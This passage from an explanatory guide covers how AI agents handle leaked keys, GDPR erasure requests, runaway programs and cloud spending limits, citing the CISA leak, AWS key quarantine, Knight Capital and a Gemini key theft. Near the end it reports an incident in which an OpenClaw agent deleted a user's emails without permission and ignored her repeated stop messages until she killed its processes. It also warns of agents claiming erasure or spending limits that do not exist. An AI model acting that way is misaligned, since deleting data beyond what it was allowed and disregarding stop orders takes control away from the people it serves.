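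No damage came to light, and CISA says, based on its logs, that nobody used the credentials outside its own environments. But Truffle Security and another outside researcher had both tested some of the keys, so the agency presumably means that it found no hostile use. KrebsOnSecurity's July follow-up quotes the GitGuardian researcher as saying that nine automated alerts went unanswered before he turned to a reporter.

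### Revoke first, then decide about the history

GitHub tells users to revoke or rotate a leaked secret first. The secret then no longer gives access, so the extra work of rewriting the history "may not be warranted". For the same reason, GitHub will help remove sensitive data from its public site only if it decides that rotating credentials can't deal with the risk.

The main lesson for an agent is that disabling the key at the provider makes it unnecessary to destroy anything in the repository. An agent that looks only at the repository sees a choice between doing too little and doing a great deal of damage, and may well pick the milder option for reasons that seem good.

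A purge is still necessary for information that nobody can revoke. If the developer uploads the firm's customer list, the firm can't disable the names and addresses as it could a key. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* warns that removing such a file, or even the whole repository, doesn't solve the problem. The CISA repository also contained detailed information about the agency's cloud systems, which stays useful to an attacker after every key in the repository has stopped working. GitGuardian also recommends a quick takedown for passwords and for SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote computers, because the same one may open many systems and nobody can guarantee that it has been changed on all of them.

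After the rewrite and the forced push, GitHub's support staff can delete the affected pull requests and cached views and clear the unreferenced data from storage. The data stays in storage if even one branch, tag, pull request or fork still refers to the old commit, according to the version of the guidance for companies that run GitHub on their own servers. GitHub can't clean other people's clones, so the firm has to ask each colleague and fork owner to do it. The purge reduces the number of copies, but nobody can be sure that it removes them all.

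GitHub warns of these side effects:

- A colleague with an old clone can bring the data back by accident with an ordinary upload.
- If colleagues keep working on the affected branches during the cleanup, the team must either repeat it or throw their work away.
- Every commit from the leak onwards gets a new hash, which breaks tools that depend on the old ones.
- Commits and tags lose the digital signatures that show who made them.
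- Closed pull requests no longer show what they changed, and open ones may lose their review comments.
- The team has to switch off any protection against forced pushes for a while.
- Someone who has an old clone can compare it with the new history and find exactly what the team wanted to hide.

Purging a key that still works may point people to it, which is a good argument against the purge. With a leaked customer list, the firm has to accept that risk, because doing nothing leaves the list open to everybody.

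An agent can safely do much of the preparation in a separate clone. It runs the rewrite there, and the tool reports how many pull requests would be damaged. The rewrite changes nothing on GitHub until the forced push, so the agent can discard the clone at any point before then. It can show the developer the finished rewrite and the number of damaged pull requests, and leave the irreversible push to her. If she agrees, it can also make the repository private so that the list isn't visible while she decides.

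### AWS's quarantine of exposed keys

AWS deliberately takes only partial action when it detects a customer's access key in public. It attaches a quarantine policy to the key's user account, which blocks actions such as starting new servers or creating new users. It then opens a support case, emails the customer and offers help with deleting the key. AWS says this protects the customer "without entirely disabling the exposed key", which could disrupt live systems. The description of the current version, which AWS last edited in March 2026, gives a narrower aim of limiting fraudulent charges while leaving existing resources unaffected.

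AWS has a reasonable case for restricting a leaked key instead of disabling it. It can see that the key is public but can't easily tell whether disabling it would stop a forgotten test or a shop's payment system. Mistaken deactivations could do great harm across all its customers, some of whom would be asleep and unable to respond right away. Someone at the firm that owns the key can usually find out what it runs, so the firm has less reason than AWS to settle for a restriction.

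But quarantine is a weaker holding step than deactivation, which stops the key from working at all. A quarantined key still works for any action not on AWS's list of blocked actions, so AWS has to extend the list whenever attackers find another use for stolen keys. The list has grown from 28 entries in the original 2020 policy to about 100 in the current one, which also blocks reading stored files. Sysdig's *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* describes how one expansion covered services that attackers had been using to mine cryptocurrency at their victims' expense.

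Critics say the current version of the policy still permits too much. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* summarizes an analysis by the cloud economist Corey Quinn, who argues that someone with a quarantined key could still do serious and in some cases lasting damage. This is one specialist's reading of the policy, and he didn't demonstrate an attack, but the policy is public, so others can check his reading.

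Customers also have to disable the leaked key themselves, and some never do. When Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys on August 10, 2026, 88% still worked. Among 7,590 active keys belonging to ordinary user accounts, it found 929 under quarantine. Of those, 112 had the original quarantine policy, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had ignored the warning for about three years or more. A temporary restriction can therefore become permanent if it has no end date, although these figures don't measure how many customers responded properly, because deleted keys would not be among the active ones. AWS could deactivate a quarantined key after, say, 30 days without a reply, and the owner could still reactivate it.

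The quarantine policy also blocks updating and deleting access keys, so an agent running on the leaked key can't disable that key once AWS has quarantined it. Someone with separate credentials has to do it. Until then, many of the agent's ordinary commands will fail. AWS tells customers in the policy's description not to remove the policy, though removing it may look like a way to fix the failures.

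## Personal data: when archiving breaks the duty to erase

A firm can't disable a customer's name, address or medical history the way it can disable a leaked key. If the law requires the firm to erase those details, it has to erase the copies themselves, and an agent that moves them to an archive has not complied.

In the EU that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*. The full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It applies to organizations established in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there, so a web shop in Ohio may have to comply. Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, for instance through a customer number. The organization that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. An outside company that handles the data on its behalf,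 such as a newsletter service, is a processor.

### Why an archived record still counts

Article 4(2) of the GDPR counts storing personal data as "processing" it, so a firm that moves a record to an archive and never opens it is still processing it. Article 6 requires a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for all processing, including this storage.

Article 17(1) of the GDPR lists six grounds for erasure:

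- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected or used them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground.
- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. If the objection is to direct marketing, the controller can't plead such a reason.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- Another EU or national law requires erasure.
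- A child's data came from an online service that relied on consent.

When one of these grounds applies, the controller must erase the data "without undue delay". If the controller no longer needs the data, it must do this even if nobody has asked. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR supports this duty with the principle of storage limitation, which lets a controller keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires.

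When the manager in the opening example types "get rid of the old customer files", the firm may already have a duty to erase them. If it does, an agent that archives the files leaves the firm in breach, and the manager is unlikely to notice because the files have disappeared from view.

An agent that looks up the rules could be misled by Article 5(1)(e), which allows longer storage for "archiving purposes in the public interest". Recital 158, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, shows that this phrase refers to archiving by bodies with a legal duty to preserve records of lasting public value, so a folder called "Archive" on the firm's shared drive doesn't qualify.

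A controller has more time to respond to an erasure request than to a leaked key. Article 12(3) gives it at most one month to tell the person what it has done about a request. It may take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month.

An agent therefore has time to ask. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody breaks into the firm's archive. If the agent waits three weeks for the manager to decide, the chance of a break-in is about 0.1%. If it archives the record and reports the job as done, and nobody looks at the archive for ten years, the chance is about 18%. Asking is a good response to most erasure requests, and the harm comes from treating the request as complete once the record is archived.

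### Following one request through the firm's systems

Suppose Ms. Keller, a former customer who last ordered four years ago, writes to the firm: "Please delete everything you have on me." The manager forwards the message to the agent and adds "please deal with this". Assume for now that the firm has no lawful reason to keep any of her data.

The mildest reading is that Keller wants her account closed. Many customer databases have a "deleted" flag for this. Once the agent sets the flag, Keller can't log in and staff can't find her record, but all her details are still in the same table. An administrator can clear the flag in seconds, and an intruder who copies the table gets her record with all the others.

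In 2025, 32 data protection authorities in Europe examined how organizations handle erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which they cooperate, combined the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). It describes organizations that let people delete an account, a profile or an app but kept the data in internal systems. Some of them seemed to believe that this met a request for erasure.

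The 764 organizations that answered are not a representative sample. The authorities contacted 7,943 organizations and chose them in different ways, and some didn't ask to see any documents. Organizations that handle erasure badly also had a reason not to answer, since the EDPB mentions fear of an investigation as one possible cause of the low response in some countries. The results are therefore better evidence of which mistakes occur than of how common they are. Most of the organizations had received no erasure requests in two years, which may explain why 17 authorities found missing or incomplete procedures.

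Keller's details are also stored outside the customer database, in her emails with the firm and in a spreadsheet of addresses that a colleague once exported for a Christmas mailing. According to the EDPB, one organization thought that erasure requests did not cover personal data in emails by default. The EDPB advises organizations to map where they store personal data, so that whoever handles a request knows where to search. Without such a map, an agent that searches for "Keller" will miss the files that contain only her customer number.

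The web shop's logs record her computer's IP address, which can be personal data. The firm may need recent logs to protect its systems, as the GDPR requires, but it would struggle to justify keeping a four-year-old log unless it were investigating a break-in. Removing one customer from a log is awkward, so the sensible solution is to delete every log after a fixed period.

The firm has also passed Keller's address to its newsletter service. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, it must tell each recipient of her data about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also tell her who the recipients are if she asks. If an agent deletes her data from the database but doesn't notify the newsletter service, Keller may get another newsletter, or the next automatic sync between the two systems may put her back in the database. If the firm has published her data, perhaps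 in a customer testimonial, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who have reused the data.

The agent's own precautions can create more copies. If it makes the backup that OpenAI recommends, for example by exporting Keller's record to a temporary file before deleting it, the firm now has a copy where nobody will think to look. Printing the record on screen can also create a copy, because the agent's session log may store the output. A trial run that reports only the number of matching records and the customer number lets the manager check the planned deletion without copying Keller's details. If the firm insists on a safety copy, the agent should make sure the copy is set to expire automatically before it deletes the original.

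### Backups

A backup is a copy of a whole system that lets an organization recover after a failure or an attack. Removing one customer's data from it can be difficult, and the EDPB accepts that changing backups is not always advisable, since they also protect the integrity of everyone else's data. An organization that leaves its backups unchanged should keep track of erasure requests and, as far as possible, repeat the erasures in any system it restores.

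Suppose the firm makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 90 days. The agent erases Keller's record on day 20, so the firm deletes the last backup containing it around day 110. On day 60, the firm discovers that an attacker has been corrupting its data for more than six weeks. It restores the backup from day 17, which brings back Keller's record. If the firm has kept a list of erased customer numbers, the agent can delete the record again the same day. The list should contain little more than numbers and dates, because a list of names would be a new file about people who asked the firm to erase their data.

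If the firm only flags the record as "deleted", the 90 days never start. It makes a new copy of the hidden record every night, so there are always about 90 copies.

Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organizations had no procedure for applying erasure requests to backups and waited until they expired or newer ones overwrote them. Others left backups out of their procedures and gave no reason. One authority found organizations that deleted data in stages over long periods, which made it hard to conclude that they had acted without undue delay.

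Nobody has yet settled how long personal data may stay in backups after an erasure request. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups, so a firm can't be certain that 90 days is acceptable. It can shorten the period, but then it can't recover from problems it discovers after the backups are deleted.

The EDPB also describes a solution that resembles a holding step. When a retention period ends, one organization's software moves a person's data from all its systems to a separate one that employees can't access. That system permanently erases the data a month later. This temporary archive gives the organization a month to notice a mistake, and the data are still erased if nobody does anything.

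### When anonymization or destroying a key is enough

The firm can keep the sales figures from Keller's orders if they no longer relate to anyone identifiable, because the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information. Many of the organizations that answered the EDPB anonymized data instead of deleting them. But several used methods that were too weak, such as masking part of the data or replacing names with codes, and some large organizations masked data less thoroughly than mid-sized ones.

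Replacing names with codes is called pseudonymization. If the agent changes "Keller" to "customer 4471" and the firm keeps a table matching numbers to names, anyone with access to the records and the table can reverse the change.

In July 2026 the EDPB opened a consultation on its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which would replace advice from 2014. Mondaq's *The EDPB’s Anonymisation Standard* (2026) explains that the risk of identification must be "insignificant" but need not be zero. The assessment covers every means somebody is reasonably likely to use, including data from other sources and foreseeable technology, so removing names and numbers will rarely be enough.

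Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) summarizes three criteria for anonymous data. The first is that no record contains a combination of details unique to one person. The second is that nobody has a realistic way to link a record to one about the same person in another dataset. The third is that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. Data that meet all three may count as anonymous, while other data need further assessment.

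Keller's order history would probably still identify her without her name. A list of 14 purchases with dates and a postcode is likely to be unique, and her bank statement would match it. The firm could add her purchases to its monthly sales totals and delete the list, but a total for a village where she was the only customer would still describe her.

As long as the firm has the table of names, it still holds Keller's personal data, even if outsiders can't decode the record. Under the draft guidelines, according to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026), data can be anonymous for a company that receives them and still be personal for the company that keeps the means of re-identification.

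The law may change slightly. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that leaves the definition of personal data unchanged and adds an article on pseudonymized data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that talks can begin only once the European Parliament agrees on its own position. Neither the draft guidelines nor the Council's text would help a firm that keeps both the coded record and the table.

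Destroying an encryption key can make data unreadable even in copies that are hard to edit. Suppose the firm has encrypted each customer's data with a separate key and stored the keys apart from the data. When Keller asks for erasure, the agent destroys her key, and her data become unreadable in the live database and in every backup at once. The GDPR doesn't mention this method. Under the test in the draft guidelines, destroying the key should be enough if nobody can realistically decrypt the data, now or with reasonably foreseeable technology.

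The method works only if the firm destroys every copy of the key, including any in backups of the system that stores the keys. The firm must also find data that it never encrypted, such as an index of email addresses that staff use to search for customers. And it must encrypt records before backing them up, because encrypting Keller's record today does not change last month's unencrypted backup. An agent that habitually keeps a copy of anything it destroys would keep a copy of the key, so the data would not be erased.

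### Retention periods and what regulators have done

Much unlawful retention of data happens without any request, because nobody has decided when to delete it. The EDPB reports that one organization couldn't tell which retention period applied to which use of data, so it applied the longest one to everything. A firm that did this might keep data on abandoned shopping carts for as long as its tax records.

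The EDPB recommends that organizations document their retention periods and any legal obligation behind them. It also praises a "data deletion matrix", a table that gives the legal basis and retention period for each type of data. An agent given an ambiguous request about "old customer files" could then follow an entry such as "newsletter data, delete 12 months after the last order", and wouldn't have to choose between a mild and a drastic reading.

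Three cases in the EDPB's report show how regulators have responded when organizations kept data too long or ignored requests to delete it. Finland's authority fined a private parking enforcement company €75,000 for several failings, including not deleting personal data it no longer needed. The Helsinki Administrative Court reduced the fine to €70,000 but upheld the authority's orders and reprimands. The Supreme Administrative Court then refused permission to appeal, so the outcome is final.

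The Dutch data protection authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no method for dealing with them. An agent that files such requests away without acting on them would leave its firm in much the same position.

Malta's data protection authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought insurance. It found no legislation that required the insurer to keep the data. An insurer might easily keep an old quotation just in case, and an agent that prefers to archive would do the same.

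These penalties are small, though the maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Some complaints end without a penalty because the organization complies during the investigation. Most of the harm from a leaked archive falls on the people whose data it contains, so a firm that considers only fines might conclude that keeping everything is cheap.

### When erasing is the mistake

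The example so far assumes that the firm has no lawful reason to keep Keller's data. In practice, a firm often has a lawful reason to keep at least some of the data. Article 17(3) of the GDPR lists five exceptions to the duty to erase.

| The data are necessary for | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and information | A newspaper's report on a politician's conduct in office |
| A legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public task | An invoice that tax law requires the firm to keep |
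| Public health | A hospital's records of an outbreak |
| Archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it | A patient's results in a long-term medical study |
| Legal claims | Emails about a product that injured somebody |

National law can restrict the right further. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, for example, mentions additional restrictions in Ireland's Data Protection Act.

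The exceptions apply only "to the extent that" the processing is necessary, so they seldom cover a whole customer file. If tax law requires the firm to keep Keller's invoice for seven years, the firm must keep it for another three. That requirement doesn't cover her browsing history, phone number or newsletter profile. An agent that archives the whole file therefore keeps too much, but deleting the whole file would destroy an invoice that the tax office may ask to see.

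Organizations seem to have lawful grounds to refuse many erasure requests. One authority told the EDPB that in most of the erasure complaints it examined, the organization did not have to delete the data. Authorities that carried out enforcement also found that organizations' rejections were generally justified. People who complain are not typical of those who request erasure, because they have usually faced a delay or a refusal. Even so, an agent that assumed every erasure request was valid would often be wrong.

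It is no safer to assume that an exception to erasure applies. More than a dozen authorities saw organizations struggle with the exceptions, and some organizations applied one without looking at the individual case. The EDPB recommends that an organization refusing or postponing erasure involve legal or compliance staff and write down its reasons. An agent can prepare the file for that decision, but it shouldn't refuse the request on its own.

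Wrongful deletion can also break the law. Under Article 4(12) of the GDPR, a personal data breach includes a security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction of data. If the firm has two customers called Keller and the agent erases the wrong customer's data, the firm still hasn't met its duty to erase and has also lost data it was required to protect. In the worst case, nobody notices until that customer makes a warranty claim and the firm can't find her purchase.

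### Restriction and legal holds

The GDPR has its own holding step, restriction of processing, which Article 4(3) defines as marking stored data to limit their future processing. The firm may use the same kind of flag that failed to erase Keller's record, provided the flag stops other uses. Hiding the record from staff would not be enough if the newsletter software kept reading it.

Under Article 18(1), a person can demand restriction in four situations:

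- She disputes the accuracy of the data, and the controller needs time to check.
- The processing is unlawful, but she prefers restriction to erasure.
- The controller no longer needs the data, but she needs them for a legal claim.
- She has objected to the processing, and the controller is checking whether its reasons outweigh hers.

While the restriction lasts, the controller may store the data. It may use them in other ways only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for important reasons of public interest. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction.

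Erasure can hurt the person it is meant to protect when she needs the data as evidence. Suppose Keller is suing the maker of a washing machine that flooded her kitchen, and the firm's repair record is her best evidence. The firm has no further use for the record and would normally have to erase it. If the agent did so in a routine cleanup, Keller would lose that evidence. Keeping the record under restriction is both the lawful option here and the less destructive one, but Keller has to ask for it, and she may not know that the cleanup is due.

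The EDPB also suggests restriction when a controller needs time to examine whether it must grant a request. If the controller has decided to erase the data but needs time for the technical work, anonymization can protect the data in the meantime. A controller that lawfully refuses to erase data should still protect them, for instance by restricting them or separating them from other data. Keller's invoice therefore belongs in an archive that the accountant can open without giving the marketing staff access.

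A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve data for actual or expected legal proceedings, can require the firm to keep a person's data because of a dispute with somebody else. Suppose another customer claims that a heater he bought from the firm caught fire, and his lawyer writes to the manager. Keller bought the same model and once complained that it smelled of burning. Her complaint may now be evidence, and the exception for legal claims allows the firm to keep it despite her erasure request.

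An agent can easily miss a legal hold because the customer database doesn't show it. The lawyer's letter is in the manager's inbox, while the agent's monthly cleanup keeps deleting records by date. Nobody can recreate the lost evidence, and a court may hold the loss against the firm. The firm should mark the affected records in the system where the agent works, and the deletion tool should block their deletion until a named person lifts the hold.

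The hold justifies keeping only the data about Keller that may matter to the claim, such as her complaint about the heater, not her newsletter preferences. Once the claim is over, the firm has to erase the complaint unless another exception applies. A hold with no review date can become a permanent archive, just as some of the AWS quarantines became permanent restrictions.

The exception for legal obligations in Article 17(3)(b) covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. A firm that receives a preservation order from an American court would therefore probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims, and show that it needs the data for that purpose. An agent should let a lawyer decide whether that exception applies, and restrict the data until then.

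### What an agent must settle before it erases

An agent that receives Keller's request needs answers to these questions:

1. Is the request really from Keller, and which customer record is hers? If the firm has reasonable doubts about her identity, Article 12(6) of the GDPR allows it to ask for more information, which also guards against forged requests.
2. Which ground for erasure applies? If Keller is still waiting for a delivery, the firm needs her address until the parcel arrives.
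3. Does a retention rule, a legal claim or a hold cover any of the data, and until what date? If the firm has no written record of these, the agent has to ask.
4. Where are the copies, including emails, exports, outside services, backups and anything the agent itself has saved?
5. Can anyone restore the data or link them to Keller after the agent has finished?

The agent can find most of the answers without deleting anything. It can restrict Keller's records on the first day if its permissions allow, search the systems, and then ask the manager a single question that takes a minute to check, such as "I found 14 records about Ms. Keller in five places. Three are invoices that we have to keep until 2029. Shall I permanently delete the other 11?"

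After the deletion, the agent should search again, because the EDPB recommends that organizations verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. It should then tell Keller that the firm has erased 11 records, why the firm is keeping three invoices, and when the last backup containing her data will expire. If the agent has only hidden her account, it must not tell her that her data are gone, because she would then have no reason to ask again or to complain to a regulator.

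## Runaway processes and spending: why slowing down is not stopping

A firm usually has a month to answer an erasure request, so its agent has time to ask, but a runaway program does more damage every minute. The total loss is the rate of damage multiplied by the time until the program stops completely. An alert doesn't change that rate, and slowing the program down only reduces it.

The earlier cost formula treated a break-in as a single event that might happen before the developer answered, but a runaway process is already doing damage. Suppose a faulty program at the small firm calls a paid AI service repeatedly, spending $600 an hour. The agent notices at 9 p.m., and the developer won't read her messages until 9 a.m.

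| What the agent does at 9 p.m. | Spending afterwards | Loss by 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Emails an alert | $600 an hour | $7,200 |
| Asks the program to exit, but it keeps running | $600 an hour | $7,200 |
| Forces the program to end, but another program restarts it at once | About $600 an hour | About $7,200 |
| Throttles the program to a tenth of its speed | $60 an hour | $720 |
| Stops the program for good within a minute | Nothing | $10 |

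Throttling the program costs less than the alert but 72 times as much as a full stop. If nobody checks the program for five days, the throttled bill also reaches $7,200.

Throttling solves the problem when speed causes the harm. If the program sends 100 requests a second to a supplier's website that can handle ten, slowing the program to five ends the harm and lets the work continue. But if each action does damage, such as sending a wrong invoice or deleting a file, slowing the program only delays the damage.

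### Ending a program on a computer

On a Linux server, the mildest way to end a program is to send it SIGTERM, a request to exit. A well-written program then saves its work, closes its files and stops. But programmers decide how their programs respond to SIGTERM, and a program stuck in a loop may not respond at all. An orderly exit can also cause damage. If the firm's invoice program finishes its queue before it exits, it will send every wrong invoice still waiting there.

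A second signal, SIGKILL, ends the program, which can't block the signal or clean up first. The program may still remain for a while if it is waiting for a disk that doesn't respond. Its work is left unfinished, so a file may contain half a report, or a customer may have paid for an order that the program never recorded. Most databases can recover because they write each change to a log first and use the log to repair the data when they restart, but ordinary files don't have this protection.

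Neither signal helps for long if something restarts the program. Servers often run a service manager, which restarts important programs when they crash and may treat a killed program the same way. A scheduler may also launch the program every ten minutes. The agent should therefore stop the program through the service manager, switch off its scheduled runs, and look for processes the program started, since these can keep running after it stops. But if the agent switches off the whole scheduler to stop one program, it may also stop the nightly backup, and nobody may notice for months.

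Linux also has a signal for pausing a program, SIGSTOP, which the program can't ignore. It freezes the program in memory until another signal lets it continue from the same point. Pausing is often the best temporary step for a runaway program because it halts the program without destroying anything. But a frozen program keeps its locks, which reserve files or records for its own use, so other programs may get stuck waiting for them. Any work it has already handed to another machine also continues.

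### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs flooded the stock market with unwanted orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

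The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the market. A program like this has to count the shares it has traded so that it stops when the customer's order is complete. In 2003 Knight stopped using an old SMARS feature called Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After the move, Power Peg had no way to stop once an order was complete.

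In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded.

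SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the position's average rate of growth, Knight would have passed that limit in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders.

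Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Reverting was a natural thing to try because the trouble had started after an update. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and new orders now triggered it on those servers as well. The SEC says this made the problem worse but doesn't say how much it added to the loss.

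Undoing the last change is usually one of the milder ways to fix a program, so an agent following the least-destructive default might well choose it. Disconnecting SMARS from the market looks more drastic, since it would have held up customers' orders. But it would have stopped Knight from buying more unwanted shares whatever the cause was, whereas a rollback works only if the diagnosis is right. Knight would still have had to deal with the shares it had already bought.

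### Trading rules that require a stop

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for a customer or the firm, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

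The capital limit works as an automatic stop because the system has to reject further orders once the firm reaches it, even if nobody is watching. Knight's main monitoring tool relied entirely on people. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

The SEC also criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system. A summary of the case by the law firm WilmerHale, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, likewise mentions controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

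Knight already had a system that automatically shut down some strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit. In October 2011, another part of the firm had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system responsible but didn't check whether its other systems could send wrong orders. A firm that writes a stopping rule for its agent after an accident could make the same mistake by covering only the program that failed.

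### When a budget doesn't limit spending

Despite its name, a cloud budget often only sends alerts and does not limit spending. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes budgets as a way to track costs and receive emails when spending passes a threshold. Spending continues after the email unless the customer sets up something more.

In February 2026, someone using a stolen API key ran up $82,314.44 in Google AI charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The key belonged to a startup of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* adds that the team removed the key, switched off the Gemini service and replaced its other credentials. Google reportedly replied that customers are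 responsible for protecting their own keys. Both articles rely on a developer's Reddit post, so the figures are his.

The charges averaged about $1,715 an hour, or $29 a minute. At a steady rate, the thief would have spent the startup's usual monthly amount in just over six minutes. Throttling the key to a tenth of that rate would still have cost more than $8,000 over the two days, nearly four years of normal spending.

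Other thefts run up charges faster. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports Google's finding that such attacks have produced more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges.

A Google Cloud customer can stop the spending by disabling billing for a project, which is Google's unit for grouping cloud services. *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how to do this automatically when costs exceed the budget. The cut-off terminates every Google Cloud service in the project, including free ones. Elsewhere, Google Cloud warns that it may permanently remove some resources, and recommends backing up the project's data. *Control resource usage with notifications* says that the customer eventually loses all the project's resources.

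After billing is restored, services may take up to 24 hours to restart, and some need a manual restart. If other projects depend on a network in the disabled project, their machines shut down too. An agent that disabled billing to stop one looping program could therefore take the firm's web shop offline for a day and lose its order records.

Even this cut-off isn't immediate, because Google's budget notifications lag behind spending. Google advises customers with limited funds to set the budget below what they can afford. Charges from before the cut-off may also take up to two days to appear on the bill.

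Google's Python code sample for the automatic cut-off starts in simulation mode, where it writes "Billing disabled. (Simulated)" to the log but leaves billing on until the developer changes a setting. This is sensible for testing, since a mistake could shut down the whole project. But an agent that installed the sample unchanged might tell the firm that it had a spending limit when it had none.

### Pausing a cloud service

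Google also documents less destructive ways to stop spending. The firm can shut down its virtual machines without deleting its stored files. It can also set a spend cap on some services, a feature Nambi (2026) announced in July in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. When spending on a service passes the cap, Google blocks new requests to that service in that project and deletes nothing. Nambi says caps on AI services take effect within minutes, whereas ordinary billing data can take hours to arrive.

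The trade site PPC Land reports that a similar cap on the Gemini API has a delay of about ten minutes, and that the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. At the Mexican startup's average rate, ten minutes cost about $290, so a $500 cap would have kept the bill below $800.

A spend cap is a good holding step, but it doesn't stop all spending. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, caps cover only four services. Requests already under way still finish, and resources such as storage continue to cost money.

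The cap also lifts automatically at the start of the next month, according to the documentation, although Nambi says it stays in place until somebody removes it. If nobody has fixed the looping program before the cap lifts, the program can spend the full amount again. Lifting the cap by hand is riskier, because the cap won't take effect again that month unless someone raises the amount. A manager who lifts it to get the firm's chatbot working may therefore leave the loop with no limit.

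After stopping the spending, the agent should check that new requests fail, because the bill does not reliably show this for the first day or two. PPC Land mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in the 20 minutes after deleting every API key. Late billing reports could explain the increase, as could the delay before a deleted Google key stops working.

### An agent that kept deleting email

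An AI agent can itself be the runaway process. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), was sorting her email with OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and not to act until she said so, but it started deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes her explanation. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

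Yue noticed and wrote to the agent from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 and 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She then ran to the Mac mini running the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports, in an AI-written summary, that she lost hundreds of emails.

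Yue had asked for the mildest behavior possible and still needed a forced stop. Telling an agent to stop, like sending SIGTERM, works only if the program reads the message and obeys it. Her rule about waiting for permission had the same weakness, because it existed only in the conversation. If she had given the agent an email login that couldn't delete anything, the compaction would not have damaged her inbox.

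This is one person's account of one failure, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore such messages. But it is a good reason to have a way to stop an agent without its cooperation, and the user needs to be able to reach that control. Emails kept disappearing while Yue ran to her computer, and a remote switch that ended the process would have saved some of them.

### Stopping the wrong job

Killing every process was acceptable because Yue owned the Mac mini. At worst, she would have lost unsaved work in other programs. On a shared computer cluster, the same action could destroy days of other people's work.

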